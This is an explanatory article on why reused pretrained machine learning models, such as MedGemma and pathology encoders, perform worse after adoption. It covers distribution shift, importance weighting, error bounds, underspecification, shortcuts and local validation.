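# Failures of reused pretrained machine learning models and the evaluation practices that catch them

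## What reusing a pretrained model involves and what the original tests cover

A pretrained model is a machine learning model that one party, the developer, trains and releases and another, the adopter, uses. The adopter may be a hospital, a research laboratory, a software company or an individual. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the model's outputs fit example data. The weights and the architecture (the arrangement of calculations that use them) together define the model. Adopters reuse models because training one takes a lot of expertise and computing power. They also inherit the developer's tests, which cover only some of the adopters' data, software and uses, so many failures first appear after adoption.

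MedGemma, a family of openly released medical models from Google, is a convenient example to follow from the original paper to later use. The models take text and medical images as input and produce text. Golden and Mahvar (2026), in *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*, report millions of downloads and describe the models as starting points for others to evaluate and adapt. The first small version, with about four billion weights, came out in May 2025, and its successor, MedGemma 1.5, in January 2026.

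### From training to the hub

A pretrained model is limited first by the data its developer chose to train it on. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training data added for MedGemma 1.5 included about 606,000 chest X-ray examples from a hospital system in India, CT and MRI scans from a network of outpatient centres in the United States, and skin images from Japan. A clinic elsewhere, with different scanners and patients, may use the model on images unlike any of these.

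The next test is the held-out test, which uses data that the developer kept out of training but usually drew from the same source. MedGemma's CT test is typical, with one US network supplying both the 282,963 training examples and the 1,229 test examples. Such a test catches a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but it does not directly measure how the model performs on data from a different network. Sellergren and colleagues added ten datasets to their evaluations for version 1.5 and mark two of them as out of distribution, meaning that they were not used at any stage of development.

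The test also fixes conditions that are easy to overlook. Sellergren and colleagues normally ran the model once per example, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness in the output) at zero, and tuned the wording of the prompts by hand on training and validation data. For CT, they used at most 85 slices per query, resized each to 896 by 896 pixels, and mapped three ranges of tissue density to the red, green and blue channels of an image. On their own CT and MRI data, they included the patient's history in the prompt and balanced the cases so that about half had the condition in question, a proportion hardly any clinic sees. An adopter who sends plain greyscale slices or leaves out the history is using a setup for which nobody has published results. The developers note that changing the prompt sometimes affected scores significantly.

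Developers usually release a model by uploading a package to a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face from which anyone can download models. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) lists the package's contents as the code, documentation and licence found in any software package, plus weights, architecture, dataset and accuracy figures. A missing file or a wrong setting can make the package behave differently from the model described in the developer's paper. The documentation includes a model card, which states the model's intended use, tests and limits. In the card for *medgemma-4b-it*, the first small version of MedGemma, Google discloses that nobody had evaluated the model on tasks that require comparing several images or in conversations of more than one turn, and that the safety tests used mainly English prompts.

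### From download to use

An adopter can download the weights or use a hosted endpoint, which is a copy of the model that a provider runs and the adopter reaches over the internet. Downloaded weights don't change, which Google Research's *MedGemma* announcement presents as an advantage for medical work. A provider can replace the model behind an endpoint without notice. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that the adopter can then roll back its own prompts and code but cannot restore the old model.

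Many adopters fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data, so its weights no longer match those in the paper. A variant that takes less compute keeps the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter works only with the exact base model it was trained on, and its behaviour with any other version is undefined. Even after a prompt is reworded, Google's *MedGemma* developer guide calls for the same level of validation as after any other adaptation.

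Conversion prepares the model for particular hardware. Its most consequential step is often quantization, which stores or computes the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and time. The converted model generally keeps its old name, so two adopters who report using "the 4B model" may be running versions with different numerical precision.

Serving a model requires an inference engine, the software that loads the weights and produces outputs. Google trained MedGemma with the JAX library, but the hub page gives instructions for running it with other programs, including Transformers, vLLM and SGLang. Different engines translate the model's operations into different low-level routines, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that this alone can change numerical results. Language models also need a chat template, the rule that converts a conversation into the exact text format used in training.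 If the template is wrong, every request is in a format the model wasn't trained on.

Deployment conditions are everything around a model in use: the data source, hardware, settings, workflow, users and their habits, and software such as filters, document search and user interfaces. Mismatched parts tend to make ordinary software crash or print an error. Cesarano and Monperrus stress that a model with mismatched parts usually keeps returning plausible answers instead.

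### Three forms of reuse

Not every adopter takes every step on this path. *Reusing Deep Learning Models* (Davis, Jajal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of reuse. *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse* (Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues, 2026) later applied this scheme to scientific papers.

- Conceptual reuse means reimplementing a published design, for instance because the licence forbids copying the code or because the adopter works in another programming framework. The adopter trains new weights, so the published score belongs to a different model.
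- Adaptation reuse means modifying an existing model for a new task, as when a laboratory fine-tunes a general image model to sort cell types. The published score describes the starting point.
- Deployment reuse means converting a finished model and running it in a new environment, such as a phone. The task stays the same, and the published score carries over to the extent that conversion, software and incoming data leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

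A single project can combine all three.

### Measures of performance

Medical prediction models have the most settled vocabulary for describing how well a model works. ADNEX, which estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant, can illustrate most of this vocabulary. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through a later test on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. This is an external validation, meaning a test of a finished model on data from a place or time not used to develop it. Testing on a random split of one dataset does not qualify. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to calling the two parts of such a split independent,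 since both come from the same source.

ADNEX estimates the probability that a tumour is malignant, and a threshold turns that probability into a decision for the surgeon. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 a benign one. Of the 316 women it did not flag, 20 had a malignant tumour and 296 a benign one.

| Measure | Meaning | ADNEX example |
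|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the condition whom the model flags | 414 of 434, or 95% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the condition whom the model leaves unflagged | 296 of 460, or 64% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of the model's alarms that are correct | 414 of 578, or 72% |
| AUROC | Probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect | 0.91 |
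| Calibration | Agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies | Malignant tumours were 23% more numerous than the predicted probabilities implied |

AUROC depends only on the order in which the model ranks people. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but no woman would reach the threshold for advanced surgery. A paper that reports only AUROC therefore does not show whether the model is well calibrated. The choice of threshold also matters, because it reflects a judgement about harms. Choosing 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. An adopter who weighs the harms differently will need a different threshold, which will change the sensitivity and specificity.

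None of these measures captures brittleness, in which small changes in input that should not matter cause large changes in output. For example, a brittle model might name a different disease when the user rewords the question. Google warns in the MedGemma card that the medical training may have made the model more sensitive to the exact prompt than the general model it was built on.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

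Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. Here, x stands for the inputs, such as an X-ray, and y for the outcome, such as pneumonia. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines three kinds of shift, known as covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of the outcome given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a hospital with older patients sends the model more X-rays of aged lungs, but the probability of disease given a particular X-ray is unchanged. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) attributes this shift to data collection, because the training set has too few of the cases that are costly or difficult to gather.

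With a changed frequency of outcomes (prior probability shift, also called prevalence shift), P(y) differs while P(x | y) stays the same: the disease is rarer or commoner but looks as it did before. Sensitivity is a calculation on the positive cases alone and specificity on the negative cases alone, so neither moves, and nor does the AUROC, as *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains. The positive predictive value does move. If p is the share of people who have the condition,

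positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

In the ADNEX test, 49% of the women had a malignant tumour. Consider a clinic where 10% do, and assume the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Among 1,000 women, it would flag about 95 of the 100 with a malignant tumour and about 321 of the 900 without. This means 23% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 72% in the test. Calibration would also be worse, because the same scan would indicate a lower probability of malignancy.

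Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, so that the same input indicates a different outcome. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of hazy patches on a chest X-ray that a doctor might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. This shift is hard to notice because the images can look the same as before, and the change appears only in the confirmed diagnoses.

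Adopters of a pretrained model often face a mixture of problems, some of which may appear only after deployment. Drift, a change over time in a deployed model's inputs, outputs or accuracy, can spoil an installation that worked well in its first month.

### Failures of the model, the installation and the claim

A reused model can give disappointing results for three reasons. In a model failure, the weights run as the developer intended but still give poor outputs on the adopter's data. In an installation failure, the weights would have been adequate, but the package or the surrounding software changed the model's inputs or outputs. In a claim failure, the published result was wrong even for the developer's own data and setup.

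MedGemma is an example of an installation failure. Seven weeks after the first release, Google fixed what its release notes call a "subtle degradation" on tasks that combine text and images. The vocabulary file lacked the marker that signals the end of an image. Text-only tasks were unaffected, so an adopter who tested the package only with written questions would not have noticed the problem. Although the mistake was the developer's, the fix was to restore the marker rather than retrain the model.

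Contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, inflates scores and is a common source of claim failures. Google says in the card that contamination is possible and advises adopters to validate on data that is not publicly available. Sellergren and colleagues replaced the original training and test split for one set of radiology questions to avoid the problem.

An adopter can separate some of these cases by rerunning the developer's own test on the local installation. A score well below the published one suggests a problem with either the installation or the developer's claim, and rerunning the test on the developer's original software helps to tell which. A matching score shows that the installation works for that kind of input, but the claim may still be wrong, because a contaminated test would produce the same inflated score again. Only fresh data of the same kind would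 expose the contamination.

### Why an accurate paper may not predict an adopter's results

A published score measures how one set of weights performed in one software setup on one sample of cases. Even if the score is correct, the model can perform differently for someone else. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons from medicine: patients vary between places, measurements vary, and both change over time.

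Some of the effects are counterintuitive. A model separates high-risk from low-risk patients less well where the patients are more alike, even if neither the model nor the disease has changed. More careful measurement can make predictions worse because the model was trained on less careful measurements. A model that works may also reduce its own accuracy, because a prediction counts as an error if doctors act on the warning and prevent the event. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that even good results at tens of locations cannot guarantee good results at the next, and they recommend a local validation study before a model goes into use.

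### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied failures after adoption in several ways. Mathematical theory establishes what a test score can guarantee about new data under stated assumptions, but not whether a given adopter's data satisfy them. Controlled experiments can identify a cause by altering the inputs, the fine-tuning or the serving software while holding the rest fixed, though the alteration the researcher chooses may be rare in practice. Independent re-tests in hospitals and laboratories measure how much performance changes under real conditions, usually with several causes that are hard to separate. Case reports trace a single failure and how someone found it, but don't show how common such failures are. Interviews, surveys and software records document what adopters do and which problems they notice, so they underrepresent silent failures. Studies of pre-adoption tests, monitoring,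 documentation and failure reports examine whether anyone could have caught the problem sooner.

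## Theory: what a test result can promise about new data

A published score comes from a sample of cases, and an adopter wants to know about other cases. Learning theory, the branch of statistics that studies prediction from data, treats the two groups as separate populations. The source distribution, S, is the population that supplied the developer's data. The target distribution, T, is the population the adopter will meet. Each assigns probabilities to pairs (x, y) of an input and its outcome. A model h then has two error rates:

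source error = P_S(h(x) ≠ y)

target error = P_T(h(x) ≠ y)

A model's source error is the probability that it is wrong on a random case from the population it was developed on. Its target error is the same probability for the population where it will be used. A developer's held-out test estimates the source error, but an adopter needs to know the target error.

### What a held-out score guarantees

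The error rate in a test of m cases will rarely equal the source error exactly. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits how far apart they are likely to be:

P(|test error − source error| ≥ α) ≤ 2 exp(−2mα²)

MedGemma's CT test had 1,229 examples. If these were independent random draws from the source, the measured accuracy would be within 3.9 percentage points of the true source accuracy with 95% confidence. Four times as many examples would halve this margin. The margin is the same whether the model has ten weights or billions. It applies only to accuracy on the source, so it guarantees nothing about accuracy at a hospital outside the US network that supplied the scans.

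The guarantee also requires test cases that played no part in building the model. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) studies what an evaluator can still conclude if the training data may have included them. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers to those cases cannot tell whether it learned the task or memorised the test. Talwar proves that accurate evaluation is then possible only if a fairly small set of distinct inputs makes up most of the distribution. CT scans don't meet this condition, since no two are identical, but a transit agency's chatbot may, because many passengers ask the price of a monthly pass and a memorised answer serves them just as well.

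### Reweighting the test when only the inputs change

Under covariate shift, where only P(x) changes, an adopter can convert a source test into an estimate for the target. Let e(x) be the probability that the model is wrong on input x. It depends only on the model and on P(y | x), so it is the same in both populations. Therefore

source error = Σ P_S(x) e(x)

target error = Σ P_T(x) e(x) = Σ P_S(x) w(x) e(x), where w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x).

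The target error is thus an average over source cases, each weighted by w(x). Estimating the error this way is called importance weighting, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits to Shimodaira (2000). With the correct weights, the estimate is right on average. Calculating the weights requires target inputs but no outcomes.

Suppose a model misreads 5% of chest X-rays taken in a radiology department and 30% of those taken at the bedside with a portable machine. The developer's data are 90% department and 10% bedside images, while the adopter's are half and half.

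source error = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%

target error = 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%

The overall error more than doubles, although the model is as good as before on each kind of image. Importance weighting gives the same result from the developer's cases. In a test of 1,000, the model makes 45 errors on 900 department images and 30 on 100 bedside images. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 and 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the weighted number of errors is 45 × 5/9 + 30 × 5 = 175 per 1,000. An adopter can only do this if the developer publishes results by subgroup or case by case, not just the overall error of 7.5%.

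Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of unweighted cases that would give an equally precise estimate. Here it is 360 rather than 1,000. If the developer's test had included only 10 bedside images, each would have a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would be about 40. One more error on a bedside image would then move the estimate by five percentage points.

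Shrinking the largest weights makes the estimate more stable but corrects less of the shift. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that the best compromise depends on things the adopter usually doesn't know, such as how severe the shift is. A large effective sample size also doesn't prove that the weights are right. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) uses a simulation to test a method that chooses weights, within a limit, to make the source inputs resemble the target inputs. At one level of mismatch, weighting cut the average error of the estimate from 0.163 to 0.046. When the source and target barely overlapped, the method's weights had a larger effective sample size than the true weights but gave a worse estimate (average error 0.126, versus 0.101).

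### Where reweighting breaks down

Importance weighting fails if the source data lack a subgroup that occurs in the target, because w(x) then requires division by zero. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, therefore require every kind of input in the target to occur in the source as well. Suppose the developer tested only adults, but the adopter's X-rays are 20% images of children, 40% department images of adults and 40% bedside images of adults. With error rates of 5% on department images and 30% on bedside images, the adult images contribute 0.4 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 14 percentage points of error. The children's images could contribute anything from 0 to 20 points, so the target error is between 14% and 34%, and testing more adults would not narrow this range.

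The method also fails under concept shift, because the 5% and 30% are then out of date. The adopter can't detect this from the weights, which are calculated from the inputs alone.

### A limit on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, allow both the inputs and their relation to the outcomes to change. The price is that they obtain an upper limit on the target error rather than an estimate. For problems with two possible outcomes, and for any model h in a class H of possible models (all linear classifiers, for instance), they prove that

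target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

A further term, omitted here, allows for estimating d from a finite sample.

The divergence, d, measures how differently the models in H could behave on the source and target populations. Any two models in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. Half of d is the largest gap between these fractions for any pair of models, so half of d ranges from 0 to 1. Because d depends only on inputs, it can be estimated from unlabelled data. In practice, researchers approximate d by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the easier they are to tell apart, the larger the divergence.

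The joint error, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model in H can achieve. It is large if the correct answer for the same input differs between the two populations, because no single model can then be accurate on both.

The proof is short. Let g be the model that achieves λ.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of g plus the rate at which h and g disagree on the target.
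2. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most ½ d.
3. On the source, h and g can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So they disagree there at a rate no higher than the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the source error of h, ½ d, and the two errors of g, which sum to λ.

The X-ray example shows how loose the bound can be. If H contains two models that disagree on exactly the bedside images, they disagree on 10% of the source and 50% of the target, so ½ d is 0.4. The bound is then 7.5% + 40% + λ, or at least 47.5%, while the true target error is 17.5%. A coin toss would have an error rate of 50%, so the bound could not help a hospital decide whether to adopt the model.

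Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, attribute the bound's looseness to the worst case built into d, which makes the bound hold for every model in the class when an adopter cares about only one. If the models in H can separate source from target inputs perfectly, ½ d equals 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%. A hospital's name printed in the corner of each X-ray might make this separation possible, even if the adopted model ignored it. Rosenfeld and Garg obtain a tighter bound by assuming that the true outcomes are no worse for the model than those predicted by a simple classifier trained to contradict it on the target. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) reports cases where that assumption fails and the target error exceeds the bound.

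Measuring λ requires outcomes from the target. Ben-David and colleagues admit that anyone with enough of them to measure λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. They dropped the term in their experiment, which used reviews of other products to predict whether Amazon reviews of clothing were positive or negative. Even without λ, the approximate distance was well above ½ for books and DVDs. As the theory predicts, more distant product types led to higher errors. Divergence may therefore help an adopter compare possible sources, even when it cannot show that any of them is good enough.

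Making the divergence small does not guarantee that a model will work on the target either. Some training methods push a model to represent source and target inputs in the same way. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, gives a constructed case where the representations match and the source error is low, but the model fails on the target because the relation between inputs and outcomes is different there.

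### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

Adopters often have plenty of inputs but few confirmed outcomes. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 new X-rays and two models that each answer "disease" or "no disease". The models agree on 800 images, and are right on 720 of those, but disagree on the other 200. If model A is right on all the disputed images, its accuracy is 92% and model B's is 72%. If B is right on all of them, the figures are reversed. The images, the models' answers and their confidence are the same in both cases, so a procedure that ignores the confirmed diagnoses must choose the same model in both and will be wrong in one. The developer's test may not help, since models with equal held-out scores can rely on different features, a problem known as underspecification.

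*After the Federation* (2026) proves a general version of this result for an organisation deciding whether to replace its current model. Without assumptions or some evidence about outcomes, no method of using unlabelled data to choose a model can guarantee that the replacement sometimes helps and never hurts.

Garg and colleagues prove that an adopter can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target from labelled source data and unlabelled target data only if the adopter's assumptions determine exactly P_T(y | x), the probability of each label y given an input x in the target. Someone who knew P_T(y | x) could build the best possible model for the target, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as solving the task.

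Plausible assumptions can also conflict. Garg and colleagues show this with covariate shift and a changed frequency of outcomes. The same conflict arises in a small example where a model flags every hazy X-ray as diseased. At the developer's hospital, 600 of 1,000 X-rays are hazy, compared with 360 of 1,000 at the adopter's clinic.

| Per 1,000 X-rays | Developer's hospital | Clinic, if P(y \| x) is unchanged | Clinic, if P(x \| y) is unchanged |
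|---|---|---|---|
| Hazy, with disease | 450 | 270 | 90 |
| Hazy, without disease | 150 | 90 | 270 |
| Clear, with disease | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| Clear, without disease | 350 | 560 | 630 |
| Error rate | 20% | 17% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 75% | 25% |

The clinic sees 360 hazy and 640 clear images under both assumptions. Its error rate is lower than the developer's under one and much higher under the other, and the clinic cannot tell from the images which assumption holds.

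Some methods return a set of possible labels with a guaranteed probability that the correct one is among them. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves that, without target labels or assumptions about how the source and target data are related, such a guarantee can force the sets to include nearly every label. Practical methods for estimating accuracy from unlabelled data must therefore rely on assumptions, whether or not their designers state them.

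### When the adopter changes the task

An adopter may also want a model for a task the developer never tested. Adopters often remove the model's final part, the head, and keep the rest, the encoder. The encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation, and the adopter trains a new rule to turn those numbers into answers for the new task. The developer's score measures the encoder and the old head together. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, October 2026) sets out a theory of what else the new rule needs.

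Reuse can fail because the encoder has lost information. An encoder trained to recognise objects in radar images might give the same representation to two images that differ only in spatial arrangement. If the new task depends on that difference, no rule applied to the representation can recover it. An encoder generally has to preserve more distinctions to support a wider range of later tasks.

Reuse can also fail when the information is still there, because the same number can mean different things for different inputs. For example, if a list of temperatures mixes Celsius and Fahrenheit without giving units, no single cutoff for fever will work on it, even though anyone who knew the units could convert every entry. Meng and colleagues prove that perfect reuse is possible exactly when the pretrained model never gives the same numbers to two inputs that need different answers.

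To isolate this fault, Meng and colleagues kept a trained encoder unchanged and applied reversible transformations to its representations. They then trained new rules on a few labelled examples. Accuracy was 41.0% without any transformation and stayed at 41.0% when every input had the same one. When the inputs were divided among two, four or eight different transformations, accuracy fell to 34.5%, 26.8% and 18.4%. When the transformations varied from sample to sample, it was 1.5%. Undoing each input's transformation during evaluation brought accuracy back to 41.0% in every condition, which shows that the information was still there. The scrambling was artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. A realistic counterpart might be a database that mixes representations from two versions of an encoder.

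A separate experiment varied how much useful information the encoder kept by adding a training objective that made it preserve a three-way distinction the later tasks used. The F1 score for recovering that distinction (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.55 to 0.96, and accuracy on the later tasks with few labels rose from 65% to 84%.

Scores on the original task did not reveal such differences. On computer-generated images of simple shapes, all 15 models had perfect accuracy on the original task, but those trained with the extra objective did slightly worse on later tasks, at about 60% compared with 64%. On photographs, the extra objective improved accuracy on later tasks by 17 percentage points, although the original scores of the paired models differed by only 0.4 points on average. The better encoder therefore depends on the later task. The choice of encoder also matters less when labels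 are plentiful. With full training data, the gap on the shape images shrank to less than half a point.

### What an adopter should measure

Hoeffding's inequality applies to the population the test cases come from, so the most direct remedy is to draw them at random from the target population and confirm their outcomes. About 740 cases are enough to estimate the error rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 185 to within 10 points. Nobody should use these cases to tune the model or choose its threshold. Estimating sensitivity for a rare condition requires more cases. If 10% of 740 patients have the disease, the estimate comes from only 74 people and has a margin of about 16 points.

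Recording the error rate and share of each important subgroup also lets the adopter recalculate the overall error if the mix of patients later changes, as in the X-ray example, provided the error rate within each subgroup stays the same. The adopter should first label cases from subgroups missing from the developer's test, because existing results put no limit on their error. An adopter who reuses an encoder should test it on the new task with the amount of labelled data that will be available. After deployment, the adopter also needs to confirm outcomes for a random sample of cases at regular intervals, since monitoring the inputs alone would miss concept shift.

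## Experiments that change the inputs

Theory does not settle how much a model's error differs between source and target data in practice. Experimenters can measure the difference by keeping the model fixed and changing only the data. They have rebuilt an old test set from scratch, tested models on data from new hospitals and cameras, corrupted images, and reworded prompts.

### A rebuilt ImageNet test

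ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a second test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They then tested existing models on 10,000 of the new images, which they released as ImageNetV2.

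Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The model with the best original score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. A test of 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one point, so chance could not explain this. Another suspect was overfitting, since researchers had tuned models against the same test images for years. In that case, later models should have improved less on the new images than on the old ones, but they improved slightly more. The scores followed the line

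new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points,

and the ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the original scores came back almost exactly.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the extra difficulty to a measurement problem. Researchers can match new images to old ones by selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that an image shows its label. With few workers per image, some ambiguous images score well by chance, so the new set can be harder than its measured frequencies suggest. After the team remeasured the frequencies and corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. An adopter who builds a small local test could make the same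 mistake and blame the model for errors caused by unusually ambiguous cases.

### Shifts between real places and times

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets whose data change for practical reasons, such as a new hospital or a later year. They trained standard models and measured performance with and without each shift.

Comparing a model's performance on old and new data can mislead, because the new data may be harder for any model. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to pick out where the crop is denser. For some datasets, Koh and colleagues therefore tested two models on the same data, after training one of them partly on data from the target distribution. For others, they tested one model on both old and new data.

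| Data | What changes | Held fixed | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue slides | Hospital | Model | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Animal photographs (F1 score) | Camera location | Model | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Python code | Software project | Model | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Wheat photographs | Continent and growing conditions | Test data | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Cell images | Experimental batch | Test data | 39.8% | 29.9% |
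| Satellite images, worst region | Year | Test data | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Online comments | Average versus worst demographic group | Model | 92.2% | 56.0% |

In the wheat, cell and satellite comparisons, both models were tested on the same images, so harder test images cannot explain the gaps. Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to make models more robust. These helped only on the online comments, where the best method raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 56% to 70%.

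### Equal scores, different behaviour

Underspecification arises when many different models fit the training data and the held-out test data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate, β, and the average number of days a person stays infectious, D. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts can be used to estimate only this rate, not β and D separately.

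If the growth rate is 0.2 per day, a β of 0.3 with a D of 10 fits the data, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. At the peak, about 30% of the population would be infected at once with the longer infectious period, but under 5% with the shorter one. A held-out test on other early case counts could not distinguish between these two fits, and which one the software returns depends on where its search started.

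Neural networks have many parameters, and training starts them at random values. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. A model's accuracy on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated images. Fine-tuning a larger pretrained model 30 times produced a similar pattern, so starting from a stronger model did not remove the problem.

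A medical experiment compared ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, differing only in their random initialization for fine-tuning. Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth type. AUROC also varied more between versions on the new camera type than on the original test, and the smaller number of images (287 versus 3,712) does not fully explain the difference. In a similar experiment on skin photographs, accuracy within some skin types varied between versions, but chance could explain most of that variation.

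An adopter receives one of these possible versions, which all score alike on the developer's test. If the developer later retrains the model and reports the same score, the adopter has to test the new version too.

### Shortcuts

Among models that fit the training data equally well, some rely on a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the developer's data but not reliably elsewhere. A constructed example with chest X-rays shows why such models can still score well on a held-out test.

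Suppose a developer pools 1,000 X-rays from a referral hospital, where 400 patients have pneumonia, and 1,000 from a general hospital, where 50 do. The hospitals use different scanners, and a model scores images only by scanner, giving every referral hospital image the same high score and every general hospital image the same low score. AUROC measures how often a model scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, counting ties as half. In 54% of such pairs, the sick patient comes from the referral hospital and the healthy one from the general hospital, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 41%, both come from the same hospital and tie. The AUROC is therefore about 0.75 on a held-out test with the same mix of patients, but only 0.5, the level of chance, within either hospital.

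A real model would probably use both scanner differences and signs of disease, so its score would be even higher. Reporting the AUROC separately for each hospital would remove the benefit of recognising the hospital, but a shortcut could still work within one hospital, for example if staff use a portable machine for the sickest patients.

D'Amour and colleagues describe a 2019 case in which Winkler and colleagues found that a skin cancer model relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the ink in the training images indicated their diagnosis. More images from the same clinics would not have fixed this, because the ink did help predict the label there. In other cases, a model can predict the label from the genuine signs alone, and it may or may not use the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to rate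 how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed with human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90), but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and US employment statistics ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathology foundation models are pretrained encoders for images of stained tissue. Staining, scanners and laboratory procedures differ between medical centres and leave visible traces in the images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) found that all the models it tested represented the centre to a large extent. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that, in that study, the centre could be predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy for nine of ten models.

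De Jong and colleagues introduced a measure called the robustness index. It starts from one image and looks up the k images with the most similar representations (they used k = 50). Then

robustness index = neighbours with the same biological class / neighbours from the same centre,

with both counts taken over the whole dataset. A value above 1 means that images cluster by cancer type more than by hospital. Only one model, Virchow2, exceeded 1. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) applies the same ratio to skin cancer slides with k = 25.

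The ratio also depends on the make-up of the data. With two equally common cancer types and ten equally large centres, a representation that carried no information would score about 5, because about half of each image's neighbours would share its cancer type and a tenth would share its centre. The index is therefore more useful for ranking models on the same images than for comparing values across datasets.

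*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* summarises a later analysis by Kömen and colleagues, in which 20 models had robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877 and none was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Standardising the stain colours and statistically adjusting the representations still left drops in performance between centres. Work on the problem continued in 2026 with *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, which tests ten models on PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 centres.

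A model can encode which centre an image came from without harming an adopter, because the classifier trained on top of it may not use that information. But in de Jong's study, images of the wrong class from the same centre accounted for the classification errors. The risk is greatest when class and centre are correlated in the adopter's own training data, for instance if most of the cancer slides come from one referral hospital. An adopter can check for this by counting the slides of each class at each centre.

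### Prompt format and wording

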